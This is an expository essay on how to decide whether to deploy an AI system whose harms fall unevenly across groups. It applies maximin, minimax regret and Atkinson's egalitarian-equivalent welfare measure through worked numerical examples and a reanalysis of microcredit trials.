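# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system whose harms fall unevenly: maximin, minimax regret and egalitarian-equivalent welfare

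## The choice to deploy, restrict or modify an AI system

An organisation that has built or bought an AI system has to decide whether to use it, for whom and in what form. A hospital might consider a model that warns of sepsis, or a court might consider a tool that estimates whether a defendant will turn up for trial. Such systems rarely affect everybody alike. Decision makers often have good evidence that most people will gain, but poor evidence about a smaller group whose members may gain a little or lose a lot.

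Evaluators often know least about smaller groups. Benchmarks and audits give no assurance about how a system performs for different groups of users, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Developers seldom check whether a model's stated probabilities match actual outcomes across the whole population, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that they check even less often within a demographic group. Past decisions can widen this gap in knowledge. A lender that turns down most applicants from one neighbourhood never learns how many of those it rejected would have repaid. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) shows how biases build up under this kind of selective feedback, with a focus on institutions whose policies systematically increase uncertainty about marginalised people.

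Welfare economics has ways of scoring outcomes in which some people do well and others badly, and decision theory has rules for choosing when the outcome is uncertain. Two of those rules, maximin and minimax regret, need no probabilities. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. The economist Eduardo Zambrano's *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) applies both rules to the egalitarian equivalent, a welfare measure that counts inequality as a loss. The paper's examples are a job training programme for disadvantaged young people and small loans to the poor. No published paper appears to apply this combination to the deployment of an AI system, so its use there rests on an analogy between releasing a system and running a social programme.

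### Options, states and welfare

An option is something the decision maker could do, and the menu is the set of options under comparison. One option is always the status quo, in which the organisation does not deploy the system. The menu may also include deploying the system to everyone, deploying it only to the groups it is known to serve well (selective deployment), and releasing a modified version.

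The available options depend partly on what the decision maker can observe about people. Manski (2005), in *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, pointed out that a planner can treat people differently only according to characteristics the planner observes, and that rules may forbid using some of these, such as race or gender. A decision maker cannot withhold an AI system from one group, for example, if nobody can tell who belongs to it.

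A state is one complete possibility for how each option would affect everyone. The decision maker lists the possible states and assumes that one of them is true, without knowing which. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe this as choice among "known unknowns". The analysis does not account for harms that nobody thought to list.

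The welfare function expresses the decision maker's goals by giving each option c a number w(c, s) in each state s. Charles Manski, the econometrician whose work supplies most of this vocabulary, has mainly used the population mean. His 2005 book set other objectives aside as beyond its scope. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) wrote that the concern with uncertainty applies equally when welfare expresses justice or fairness. Zambrano's work addresses uncertainty under welfare functions of that kind.

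These three ingredients are sometimes enough to rule an option out. Option c is weakly dominated if the menu holds another option d such that

- w(d, s) ≥ w(c, s) in every state s, and
- w(d, s) > w(c, s) in at least one state.

Whatever the truth is, d does no worse than c, and it may do better. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls the advice to respect dominance "close to universally accepted". The rules that come after it are less widely accepted. Dominance depends on the welfare function, however, so the same facts can leave an option dominated under one function and defensible under another.

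The choice becomes difficult when two or more options remain. Suppose one option is better in state 1 and another is better in state 2, and the decision maker does not know which state holds. As Manski (2024) puts it in the chapter *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, maximising welfare is then logically impossible. The decision maker can only look for a reasonable way to choose. The usual way is to attach a probability to each state and take the option with the highest expected welfare.

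Ambiguity is uncertainty for which no credible probabilities are available. The term goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, whose 1961 experiment had people draw balls from two urns, one with a known mix of colours and one with an unknown mix. Macroeconomists use the term Knightian uncertainty and climate scientists use deep uncertainty, which Manski (2026) lists as closely related terms in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*.

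Many decision theorists reject the idea that probabilities can be unavailable. Bayesians hold that a rational person always acts as if they had some probability distribution in mind. They can cite the mathematical result that, under fairly general conditions, any undominated option maximises expected welfare under some distribution over the states. They conclude that one might as well pick a distribution and maximise. Manski replies that the result doesn't help decide which distribution to pick, which is the whole difficulty.

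How much this dispute matters for AI depends on the system. A developer with outcome records from many earlier releases of similar products may have a defensible estimate of the probability of harm, and should use it. When the system is a new kind and the affected group hardly appears in the data, a stated probability is likely to be a guess.

### From Wald to Manski

The framework comes from the mathematician Abraham Wald, who developed statistical decision theory, a theory of how to act on sample data, in papers of 1939 and 1945 and a treatise of 1950. A decision rule specifies in advance which action to take for each possible data set. Wald judged a rule by its average performance across possible samples, separately in each state of the world. When no prior distribution was known, he thought it reasonable to guard against the worst state. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951.

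Economists made little use of statistical decision theory for half a century. Manski's 2019 paper recounts that Trygve Haavelmo, who founded the probabilistic approach to econometrics, knew Wald in the United States during the war and cited him with approval in his 1944 thesis. But the collection that Tjalling Koopmans edited in 1950, a landmark of the new field, did not mention statistical decision theory. Econometricians concentrated on estimating models, and it became common to choose whatever policy would be best if the estimate were exactly right.

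Manski connected Wald's theory with a problem about evidence. A planner must assign treatments to a population, and wants to learn from people who have already received them. Nobody can observe how a person who received one treatment would have fared under another. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this gap, so the evidence may narrow an effect only to a range (partial identification). In *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, Manski (1999) considered a planner who observes only what happened under past practice and assumes nothing about how people came to receive their treatments. He showed that the range of possible differences in mean outcome between any two treatments then always includes zero, so no way of assigning the treatments is dominated.

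Manski (2000) fully stated the link between identification and ambiguity in *Identification problems and decisions under ambiguity*. In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, Manski (2004) then studied minimax-regret choice with data from a randomised experiment.

This work challenged the convention of adopting an innovation only if a hypothesis test rejects the claim that it performs the same as the status quo. Such tests typically allow a 5% chance of adopting an innovation that makes no difference and a 10 to 20% chance of missing one that does. Manski objects that the theory of testing does not justify these figures or account for how much an error reduces welfare. The objection also applies to AI. If a trial finds "no significant harm" to a small group, the system may be harmless to that group, or the trial may have included too few of its members to detect a large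 harm.

### Deployment as a treatment

In this literature, a treatment is one of several mutually exclusive things that can happen to a person, such as a drug, a prison sentence or a training place. Access to an AI system fits this definition, and evaluators already study it as a treatment. *Principles and Guidelines* defines its subject as randomised trials that measure "the causal effect of AI access or use" on an outcome. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) gives the example of a trial that randomly assigns physicians to work with or without a diagnostic model and compares their patients' outcomes.

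A system that only makes predictions can cause harm even when its predictions are accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show this with a hypothetical cancer centre that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer of them. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and treats only the patients it expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the new policy withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited, and they die sooner. The model would still pass an audit of predictive performance, because the patients it harms are those it had already predicted would die early, and so it separates long from short survivors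 as well as before, or better.

In real deployments too, a system can predict accurately without helping people. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that deploying a prediction system amounts to changing policy, and that evaluators should judge it as a policy change. The results they survey are mixed. A data-driven advising scheme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial, while an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak or no effects.

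Judging a system as a policy also determines what to compare it with. Liu and colleagues use Johnson and Zhang's term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the model. For a pretrial risk tool, this is the unaided discretion of judges, which may be either more or less biased than the tool. The status quo also includes any trend already under way before launch. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) illustrates this with outcomes that were already improving when the system arrived. Average outcomes were higher after deployment than before, but lower than expected from the earlier trend, so the estimated effect of the system was negative.

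The analogy with a drug is imperfect. A drug's formula stays the same, while developers update an AI system, change its prompts and fine-tune new variants, so a trial result applies to the version tested. Manski's 2005 analysis assumes that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. A hiring tool violates this assumption if it helps some applicants get jobs that would otherwise have gone to people who never used it.

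### A running example

A small hypothetical case shows how the rules work. Group A makes up 80% of users and group B 20%. Outcomes are scored on a scale where higher is better, and everyone in a group has the same score. Scores must be comparable between people, so that a person at 40 is worse off than a person at 60, and ten points must be worth the same anywhere on the scale.

Trials have established how the system affects group A. For group B, there are two possible states, one bad and one good, with no credible probabilities for either.

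| Option | Group A | Group B, bad state | Group B, good state | Mean, bad state | Mean, good state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 60 | 40 | 40 | 56 | 56 |
| Deploy to all | 70 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 66 |
| Restrict to A | 70 | 40 | 40 | 64 | 64 |
| Modify | 65 | 36 | 48 | 59.2 | 61.6 |

Each mean weights the groups by their size. For instance, deploying to all in the bad state gives 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60. The modification halves group A's gain but narrows the range of results in group B. The table has only two states, on the assumption that whatever makes the original system harmful to group B makes the modified one harmful too. If the two versions could fail independently, the table would need four states.

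The first menu contains only the status quo and deployment to all. The mean is 60 or 66 with the system, depending on the state, and 56 without it. An evaluator who looks only at averages therefore finds the status quo dominated, and has no dilemma and no reason to find out more about group B.

Choosing from the full menu is harder, even for that evaluator. Restricting the system to group A scores 64 in both states and dominates both the status quo and the modified system. It does not dominate deployment to all, which scores lower in the bad state but higher in the good one. If the bad state had probability p, deployment to all would have an expected score of 66 − 6p and would beat restriction whenever p was below one third. Under ambiguity, the evaluator has no value for p and so cannot make this comparison.

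The verdict against the status quo depends on the mean letting group A's gains offset group B's losses, although that verdict looks secure by comparison. In the bad state, deployment halves group B's outcome from 40 to 20. This lowers the population mean by 4 points, while group A's gain of 10 raises it by 8. Even if group B's outcome fell to zero, the mean would still be 56, the same as under the status quo.

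## The egalitarian equivalent as a score for unequal outcomes

Deployment to all has a higher mean outcome than the status quo, even in the state that is bad for group B. An evaluator who disagrees with ranking the options this way needs a score that gives more weight to people who have less, such as the egalitarian equivalent (ee). The ee is the outcome level that, if everyone had it, the evaluator would judge as good as the actual unequal distribution. Suppose half of a population is at 40 and half at 60, and the evaluator would judge it just as good if everyone were at 48. The ee is then 48, two points below the mean of 50.

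### How the measure works

The evaluator first chooses a function f that converts a person's outcome y into a contribution to social welfare. The function rises with y, because more is better. For an evaluator who dislikes inequality it is also concave, which means that each extra point adds less than the one before. The ee is the average of these contributions, converted back into an outcome by the inverse of f:

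ee = f⁻¹(average of f(y))

The ee equals the mean when everyone has the same outcome, and lies below it when outcomes differ and f is concave. A concave f is consistent with a scale on which every point is worth the same, because a person's score measures how well off they are, while f represents how much priority the evaluator gives to the badly off.

The average of f(y) would rank known distributions in the same order, but the ee is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the outcomes. A theorem by the economist Marc Fleurbaey gives a further reason to use the ee when the state is uncertain.

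Anthony Atkinson introduced the measure for incomes in 1970 and called it the "equally distributed equivalent" income. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969. According to *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), Atkinson drew on contemporary work on risk aversion, where the close parallel is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person would accept in place of a gamble. He measured inequality as the proportion by which the equally distributed equivalent falls below mean income.

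He also proposed a family of functions with a single parameter, the inequality aversion γ:

- f(y) = y^(1−γ) / (1−γ) when γ is not 1
- f(y) = ln y when γ is 1

The ee is then the arithmetic mean at γ = 0, the geometric mean at γ = 1 and the harmonic mean at γ = 2. The value of an extra point to someone at level y is proportional to y^(−γ), so a point for a person at 20 counts 3.5 times as much as a point for a person at 70 when γ = 1, and 12.25 times as much when γ = 2. As γ grows without limit, the ee approaches the outcome of the worst-off person.

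The term "egalitarian equivalent" has a different meaning in the theory of fair division. *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations* (Pazner and Schmeidler, 1978) applies it to a division of goods if there is some reference bundle, say three loaves and two bottles of wine, that every person considers exactly as good as their own share. Each person judges by their own tastes, so nobody has to compare one person's well-being with another's. This criterion is a test that a division passes or fails, whereas the ee in Atkinson's sense is a number and requires outcomes that are comparable between people.

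### Scores for the running example

At γ = 2, the ee is 1 divided by the average of 1/y. Deploying to all in the bad state leaves 80% of users at 70 and 20% at 20, so the calculation is:

- group A: 0.8 / 70 = 0.01143
- group B: 0.2 / 20 = 0.01000
- total: 0.02143
- ee = 1 / 0.02143 = 46.7

Group B makes up a fifth of the users but accounts for nearly half of the total, so the score falls far below the mean of 60. The same method gives the other scores, shown here with the scores for other values of γ.

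| Option and state | γ = 0 (mean) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, either state | 56.0 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 53.7 |
| Deploy to all, bad | 60.0 | 54.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Deploy to all, good | 66.0 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Restrict to A, either state | 64.0 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 58.9 |
| Modify, bad | 59.2 | 57.8 | 56.0 | 53.9 |
| Modify, good | 61.6 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 60.2 |

At γ = 2, deployment to all no longer dominates the status quo, because it scores 7.9 points lower in the bad state, though it still scores 10.3 points higher in the good one. Given group A's gain, deployment breaks even with the status quo when group B's outcome is 29, compared with zero under the mean.

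Restricting the system to group A still beats the status quo in both states at every γ, because group A gains and nobody loses. But at γ = 2 it is ahead of the modified system by only 0.2 points in the good state, and at γ = 3 it is behind.

These results depend on where the outcome scale has its zero. Atkinson's functions are scale-invariant, so doubling every outcome doubles every ee and leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding a constant can change the ranking. If every score in the example were 100 points higher, all gains and losses would be the same size as before, but in the bad state deployment to all would score 156.9 and the status quo 155.6. Income and years of life have a natural zero, but a rating of service quality may not, and the evaluator then has to decide what zero means before γ can be interpreted.

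The ee also does not depend on who is in which group or who has lost something. The score would be the same if an equal number of people scattered at random across the population had fallen to 20. *Measuring inequality and welfare when some inequalities matter more than others* (2024) proposes a different measure that gives inequality between groups priority over inequality within them, for studying topics such as ethnic discrimination.

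The ee can rise even when deployment harms a well-off group. Suppose deployment lowers group B from 90 to 70 and raises group A from 60 to 70. The mean rises by 4 points, and the ee at γ = 2 rises by more, 5.7 points, because the two groups are now equal. An evaluator who objects to making anyone worse off, however well off they are, needs a separate rule against it.

### What group averages hide

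The example has so far assumed that everyone in a group has the same outcome. Suppose instead that group B's average of 40 under the status quo comes from half its members being at 20 and half at 60. The mean for the whole population is still 56. The ee at γ = 2 falls from 54.5 to 50:

1 / (0.8/60 + 0.1/20 + 0.1/60) = 50

An ee calculated from group averages is therefore always too high if outcomes vary within the groups. The error can also change a ranking, since outcomes may vary more within groups under one option than under another. In the bad state, the modified system appears to beat the status quo by 56.0 to 54.5. But if group B's average of 36 under the modified system comes from half its members being at 20 and half at 52, the true score is 52.0, and the status quo is better as long as everyone in group B is at 40 without the system.

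Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting each group's ee instead of its mean, which requires outcome data on individuals. The ee of a group split between 20 and 60 is 30, and using 30 for all of group B gives the correct total of 50. Random errors in individual scores have the opposite effect, because they look like inequality and lower the ee.

### A reanalysis of microcredit trials

This kind of spread changed the conclusion when Zambrano applied the ee to trials of microcredit. The economist Rachael Meager had combined randomised trials that expanded access to small loans in seven countries. Zambrano used the five trials with data on household consumption and compared the effect on mean consumption with the effect on the ee at γ = 2. Effects below are in dollars per two weeks, at 2009 prices and adjusted for purchasing power. The last two columns give Meager's estimates of the effect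 near the bottom and near the top of the consumption distribution.

| Country | Effect on mean | Probability above zero | Effect on ee | Probability above zero | Effect at 5th percentile | Effect at 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | +13.82 | 82.5% | −3.11 | 14.3% | −5.2 | +52.4 |
| India | +3.00 | 83.1% | −1.20 | 29.1% | −2.0 | +16.0 |
| Mexico | +5.65 | 97.5% | −3.76 | 2.7% | −4.7 | +34.1 |
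| Mongolia | +8.58 | 88.1% | −1.35 | 35.0% | −3.0 | +38.4 |
| Morocco | −2.57 | 22.7% | +2.55 | 82.4% | +4.3 | −18.8 |

In four countries the estimated effect on the mean is positive and the effect on the ee is negative. In Morocco the signs are reversed. In the first four countries, the percentile estimates show consumption rising a great deal at the top of the distribution and falling slightly at the bottom. The large gains at the top raise the mean, but the ee falls because at γ = 2 a dollar counts for far more at the bottom. In Morocco, the poorest households gained a little and the richest lost more.

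Meager's model makes the mechanism exact. It treats consumption as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ. The ee is then

ee = exp(μ + ½(1−γ)σ²)

At γ = 0 the ee is the mean, and a wider spread raises it. At γ = 2 the coefficient on σ² is negative, so a wider spread lowers the ee by the same factor as it raises the mean. Loans that widened the distribution without moving the median would raise the mean and lower the ee at γ = 2.

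Only the result for Mexico is close to certain. For Mongolia, there is about a one in three chance that the loans raised the ee. The results also depend on the lognormal curve. Its two parameters cannot describe a change confined to the top of the distribution, so large gains among the richest households widen the fitted spread and tend to pull down the fitted bottom. Zambrano also reports the simple difference in average consumption between treated and untreated households, which is very different from the model's estimate in Bosnia (−1.59) and Mongolia (+50.45). The trials show convincingly that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but outside Mexico they are weaker evidence that microcredit harmed the poor.

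### Choosing γ

Economists usually explain γ with Arthur Okun's leaky bucket, which carries money from a richer person to a poorer one and loses some on the way. If the donor is twice as rich as the recipient, an evaluator with γ = 2 would take up to $4 from the donor to give the recipient $1, and one with γ = 3 would take up to $8.

Put like this, even γ = 2 sounds extreme, since it accepts wasting three quarters of the money. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, point out that these ratios hold only for very small transfers. A more moderate-sounding principle is to accept transfers in proportion to what each person starts with, so that a donor who is twice as rich as the recipient gives up $2 for every dollar the recipient gets. An evaluator who accepts every such transfer that leaves the donor at least as rich as the recipient must have a γ of at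 least 2. People might therefore reject a value of γ under one description and accept it under another.

Their own proposal is to ask how much one person may lose for another's gain. Two people, Ana and Ben, start at the same level. Ben's outcome then rises without limit, and Ana's falls by just enough to keep social welfare constant. Ana's protected income is the level below which she can never fall.

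Suppose both start at 60 and γ is 2, so welfare is constant as long as 1/Ana + 1/Ben = 2/60. If Ben rises to 120, Ana can fall to 40 without reducing welfare. If he rises to 600, she can fall to 31.6. She cannot fall below 30, however high he rises.

For any γ above 1, Ben's contribution f(y) is negative and approaches zero as his outcome grows. In the limit, f(Ana) = 2f(60), so Ana keeps a fraction 2^(1/(1−γ)) of her starting level. This is one quarter at γ = 1.5, one half at γ = 2 and about 71% at γ = 3. When γ is 1 or less, f has no upper limit, so a large enough gain for Ben can justify taking everything Ana has. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider this hard to defend, and note that applied studies of inequality often use γ values of 0.5 and 1.

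The same question shows a weakness in the main alternative to Atkinson's family, the Kolm–Pollak functions f(y) = −e^(−αy). These functions avoid the problem of the zero point, because adding a constant to every outcome does not change their rankings. But they limit Ana's loss to a fixed number of points, (ln 2)/α, whatever her starting level, so someone who starts with fewer points than that has no protection.

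The protection of one half at γ = 2 applies only when there are two people. If two others gain, Ana keeps a third. Zambrano's *Inequality Sensitive Treatment Effect Estimation* gives the general case, in which one person out of n keeps a fraction n^(1/(1−γ)) while everyone else gains without limit. In a population of a thousand, that fraction is 0.1% at γ = 2.

For a group that makes up a share s of the population, the same algebra gives a protected fraction of s^(1/(γ−1)). Group B, with 20% of users, would keep 20% of its starting level at γ = 2 and 45% at γ = 3. A group with 1% of users would keep 1% and 10%, respectively. Protecting half of the starting level would require γ to be about 3.3 for group B and about 7.6 for the smaller group. An evaluator who chooses γ = 2 because it seems to protect half of what people have would protect much less than half for small minorities.

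These worst cases assume that everybody else can gain without limit, but many outcome scales have a maximum. If both groups started at 60 and group A could rise no higher than 100, group B would keep at least 23 points at γ = 2, or 38% of its starting level.

### What surveys say about γ

Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite two survey estimates of people's aversion to income inequality, averaging 2.9 and 3.27. Only the second is about income.

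The figure of 2.9 comes from *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment* (Venmans and Groom, 2021), which studied attitudes to unequal environmental quality among 363 participants, mainly students at the University of Mons. In one task, participants decided whether a sand-extraction company should close off part of a forest in a greener region or a smaller part in a less green one. The average γ was 2.9 for inequality between places at the same time. For inequality between the present and the future, it was 2.0 if the environment was getting worse and 1.4 if it was improving.

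The figure of 3.27 comes from *Inequality Aversion in Income, Health, and Income-related Health* (Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei, 2019), which surveyed 1,964 residents of Ontario about an imaginary country. Some chose between the actual Canadian distribution of income and a more unequal one with a mean 10% higher. Others made a similar choice about healthy life expectancy, where the more unequal distribution had a mean 1% higher. The average γ for health was only 1.17, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Few respondents were close to that average, since nearly half had a γ below 1 and nearly half had one above 3. A model with two types of respondent found that the types were almost equal in size, with average γ values of 0.3 and 7.3.

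The method of asking affects the results as much as the subject does. Hurley and colleagues report that earlier income studies using the leaky bucket found values of 0.2 to 0.3, while those in which people chose between whole distributions found values of 2 to 3.

There is little reason, then, to apply a value for income to every harm an AI system might cause. A value between 2 and 3 has some support if the system affects people's pay. For a system that predicts sepsis, the health results are more relevant, and they show that the public is divided. Harms such as wrongful detention or loss of privacy may not be measurable on the same scale as the benefits.

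Estimates based on income also risk double counting. People may favour a poorer person because an extra dollar does that person more good, or because they care about equality itself. Venmans and Groom state that their method measures the two motives together and cannot separate them. If an outcome score already measures how well off people are, it already accounts for the first motive, so the appropriate γ is probably lower than one estimated from a survey about money.

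An evaluator can handle this uncertainty by calculating the scores for a range of γ values and checking which comparisons change. In the running example, the status quo scores higher than deployment to all in the bad state whenever γ is above about 0.86. The averages of 2.9 and 3.27 therefore rank these two options the same way, but the two types of respondent in the Ontario health survey would rank them differently. The modified system scores above the status quo in the bad state until γ reaches about 3.2, so the two averages give different rankings for that comparison.

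## Why the distribution is scored before the uncertainty

The egalitarian equivalent reduces everybody's outcomes in one state to a single number. A decision maker who doesn't know the state has one number per state for each option, and still has to combine them. They could also work in the opposite order, first combining the states into a prospect for each person and then measuring the inequality between those prospects.

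The order of scoring can change the choice. Suppose that the bad state in the running example has a known probability of 60%, and that γ is 2. If the distribution is scored first, deployment to all has an ee of 46.7 in the bad state and 64.8 in the good one. The probability-weighted average is 53.9, so the status quo is better, at 54.5. If the uncertainty is scored first, members of group A have 70 for certain and members of group B have an expected outcome of 32. The ee of that distribution is 56.6, so deployment is better. The second calculation gives a higher score because it averages group B's good and bad outcomes before measuring inequality.

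### Three approaches and their problems

Economists call an evaluation ex ante if it is based on people's prospects before anyone knows the state, and ex post if it is based on the outcomes people end up with. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) compared three established approaches and raised an objection to each.

Utilitarians maximise the sum of people's expected utilities, and they get the same total whether they first add across people or average across states. Fleurbaey objects that they ignore how utility is distributed. But the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that an evaluator must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities if they maximise expected social welfare and follow people's expected utilities whenever everyone agrees. Anyone who wants to give weight to equality therefore has to drop one of these two conditions.

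Ex ante egalitarians drop the first. They apply inequality aversion to people's expected utilities, and Fleurbaey uses climate change to illustrate the problem with this. Suppose climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution will be much worse than it would have been without climate change. But because everyone might gain, nobody's expected utility need fall, and an ex ante egalitarian would have to call the change harmless while knowing that the outcome will be worse. For example, suppose two regions of equal size start at 50, and one will rise to 80 while the other falls to 20, with each equally likely to be the one that gains. Everyone's expected outcome is still 50, but the ee at γ = 2 is certain to fall to 32.

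Ex post egalitarians drop the second condition. They usually take the average of f(y) in each state, for some concave f, and maximise its expected value. Fleurbaey's objection concerns cases with no inequality. Suppose a coin toss will put everyone at 40 or everyone at 60, so each person's expected outcome is 50. An evaluator who uses f(y) = −1/y would rather put everyone at 49 for certain. This lowers everyone's expected outcome without making them more equal, since they are equal either way.

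The difference between ex ante and ex post evaluation matters most when everyone faces a small risk but a few people will be severely harmed. Mongin and Pivato report in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that ex post evaluation typically justifies spending more to prevent such harms, such as those from pandemics and terrorist attacks. A face-recognition system that will lead to a handful of wrongful arrests creates the same kind of harm.

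### From three axioms to one rule

Fleurbaey looked for a rule that avoids all three problems. He assumed known probabilities and outcomes that are comparable between people. He also assumed that a person's expected outcome correctly measures how good a prospect is for that person. He then imposed three axioms:

- **Dominance:** if one option leads to a distribution at least as good as another's in every state, it is at least as good overall.
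- **Pareto for equal risk:** if two options both leave everyone equal in every state, the one that gives everyone a higher expected outcome is better.
- **Pareto for no risk:** if two options involve no uncertainty, and everyone is better off under one of them, that one is better.

The proof has three steps.

1. By Pareto for no risk, an equal distribution becomes better as everyone's level rises. For any unequal distribution there is therefore a single level at which equal distributions switch from being worse than it to being better. This level is its ee.
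2. In each state, replace the actual distribution with one in which everyone is at the ee. The replacement is as good as the original in every state, so by dominance the whole prospect is as good as before.
3. Everyone is now equal in every state. By Pareto for equal risk, the evaluator must rank such prospects by everyone's expected outcome, which is the expected value of the ee.

Without an assumption of continuity, a distribution might not be exactly as good as its ee, so Fleurbaey raises or lowers the ee by a tiny amount in the second step.

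In the running example, the proof replaces deployment to all with a prospect in which everyone is at 46.7 in the bad state and 64.8 in the good one. If the bad state has a probability of 60%, everyone's expected outcome is 53.9, the score from the first calculation above. Fleurbaey calls the rule the expected equally distributed equivalent.

The conclusion that society should maximise an expected value comes entirely from the cases in which everyone faces the same risk; the axioms do not assume it. The axioms also do not require any aversion to inequality, since the mean satisfies all three, so the evaluator still has to choose γ.

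The rule can override people's unanimous judgement of their own prospects when the results will be unequal. Suppose a coin toss gives either Ann or Bob 4 and leaves the other with 0, while the alternative gives each of them 2. Both have an expected outcome of 2 under either option, but an inequality-averse evaluator using the rule prefers the equal split, and would still prefer it if a slightly larger prize made both of them favour the toss. Fleurbaey replies that Ann and Bob are indifferent only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, one would want the toss and the other the equal split. The evaluator doesn't know who will win, but already knows that one of them will win and the other will lose.

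### Choosing without probabilities

The first two steps of the proof do not use probabilities, which suggests a way to extend the result to ambiguity. Zambrano assumes that the evaluator already has a rule for choosing on behalf of one person under uncertainty. If everyone were equal in every state, the evaluator would treat society as that one person. Under standard conditions of continuity, dominance and Pareto, the evaluator should then apply the same rule to the list of egalitarian equivalents, one for each state. An evaluator who would use maximin for one person should therefore choose the option with the highest worst-case egalitarian equivalent.

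Zambrano applies this theorem, from a companion working paper, to maximin and minimax regret. Minimax regret is the less obvious fit because its ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, provide independent support for scoring the distribution before the uncertainty. They also start from dominance and a Pareto principle for prospects without inequality, and replace the outcome in each state with an equal distribution that is equally good. Their method does not require society to maximise expected utility. They find that most of their analysis still holds when probabilities are unknown, but that they then face the new problem of how to combine the beliefs of people who disagree.

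### Why the unit matters

Converting the average of f(y) back into an outcome does not change the ranking when the state is known, but it can change the choice under uncertainty. Zambrano shows this with two prospects for three people, where state 1 has probability two thirds and state 2 has probability one third.

| | Prospect a, state 1 | Prospect a, state 2 | Prospect b, state 1 | Prospect b, state 2 |
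|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 4.93 | 2 | 6.21 | 1 |
| Mean of logarithms | 1.60 | 0.69 | 1.83 | 0 |

The geometric mean is the ee at γ = 1, and the mean of the logarithms is the same measure in log units. The expected geometric mean is 3.95 for prospect a and 4.48 for prospect b, while the expected mean of the logarithms is 1.29 for a and 1.22 for b. An evaluator would therefore choose b using the geometric mean and a using the mean of the logarithms, despite having the same attitude to inequality in both cases.

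The two units imply different attitudes to uncertainty. Taking logarithms shrinks differences between high values and stretches differences between low ones, so prospect b's poor result in state 2 counts for more. Everyone is equal in state 2, so inequality cannot justify the extra weight there. Zambrano says this attributes to evaluators a degree of risk aversion they do not have. Fleurbaey found the same fault in ex post egalitarianism. An evaluator who wants to be cautious on society's behalf can apply that caution openly to the ees.

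The running example shows the same problem without probabilities. Suppose the only options are the status quo and deployment to all, and γ is 2, so the measure before conversion is the average of −1/y. An option's regret in a state is how far it falls short of the best option in that state.

| Option | ee, bad state | ee, good state | Largest regret | Average of −1/y, bad state | Average of −1/y, good state | Largest regret |
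|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 54.5 | 54.5 | 10.3 | −0.0183 | −0.0183 | 0.0029 |
| Deploy to all | 46.7 | 64.8 | 7.9 | −0.0214 | −0.0154 | 0.0031 |

Minimax regret picks deployment when the scores are egalitarian equivalents, and the status quo when they are averages of −1/y. Maximin picks the status quo in both cases. Maximin only compares the two options' worst-case scores, so a change of unit that preserves the order of the scores cannot change its choice. Regret is a difference between scores, so it also depends on how far apart the unit places them.

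Calculating regret in the wrong unit can remove the effect of inequality aversion. Suppose each person has only two possible outcomes, such as getting a loan or being refused. If f assigns 1 to the good outcome and 0 to the bad one, the average of f is the share of people who get the loan. An evaluator who calculated regret from that share would make the same choice at every γ. Zambrano points out that inequality aversion affects the choice in this case only if the evaluator calculates regret from the ee.

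The ee is the right unit only if, as Fleurbaey assumes, a person with an even chance of 40 or 60 on the outcome scale is exactly as well off in prospect as someone with 50 for certain. Income does not meet this condition for many people, who would accept less than $50,000 for certain to avoid an even gamble between $40,000 and $60,000. Fleurbaey and Zuber's method deals with this by allowing the measure that compares people to differ from the one that reflects their attitudes to risk. An evaluator who uses a single scale for both purposes should check that it meets the condition.

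### Harms that strike people together

Scoring the distribution first also makes the evaluation depend on whether people's bad luck coincides. Suppose two people are at 60, and each has a 50% chance of falling to 20. The expected ee at γ = 2 is:

- 30 if exactly one of them is certain to fall
- 35 if their risks are independent
- 40 if either both fall or neither does

Each person's prospect is the same in all three cases, so an ex ante egalitarian would be indifferent between them. An ex post egalitarian who used the average of −1/y would be indifferent too. Fleurbaey finds the same order for hazards that kill. His rule gives the highest priority to reducing a hazard that will certainly kill one of two people and the lowest to reducing one that will kill both or neither, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

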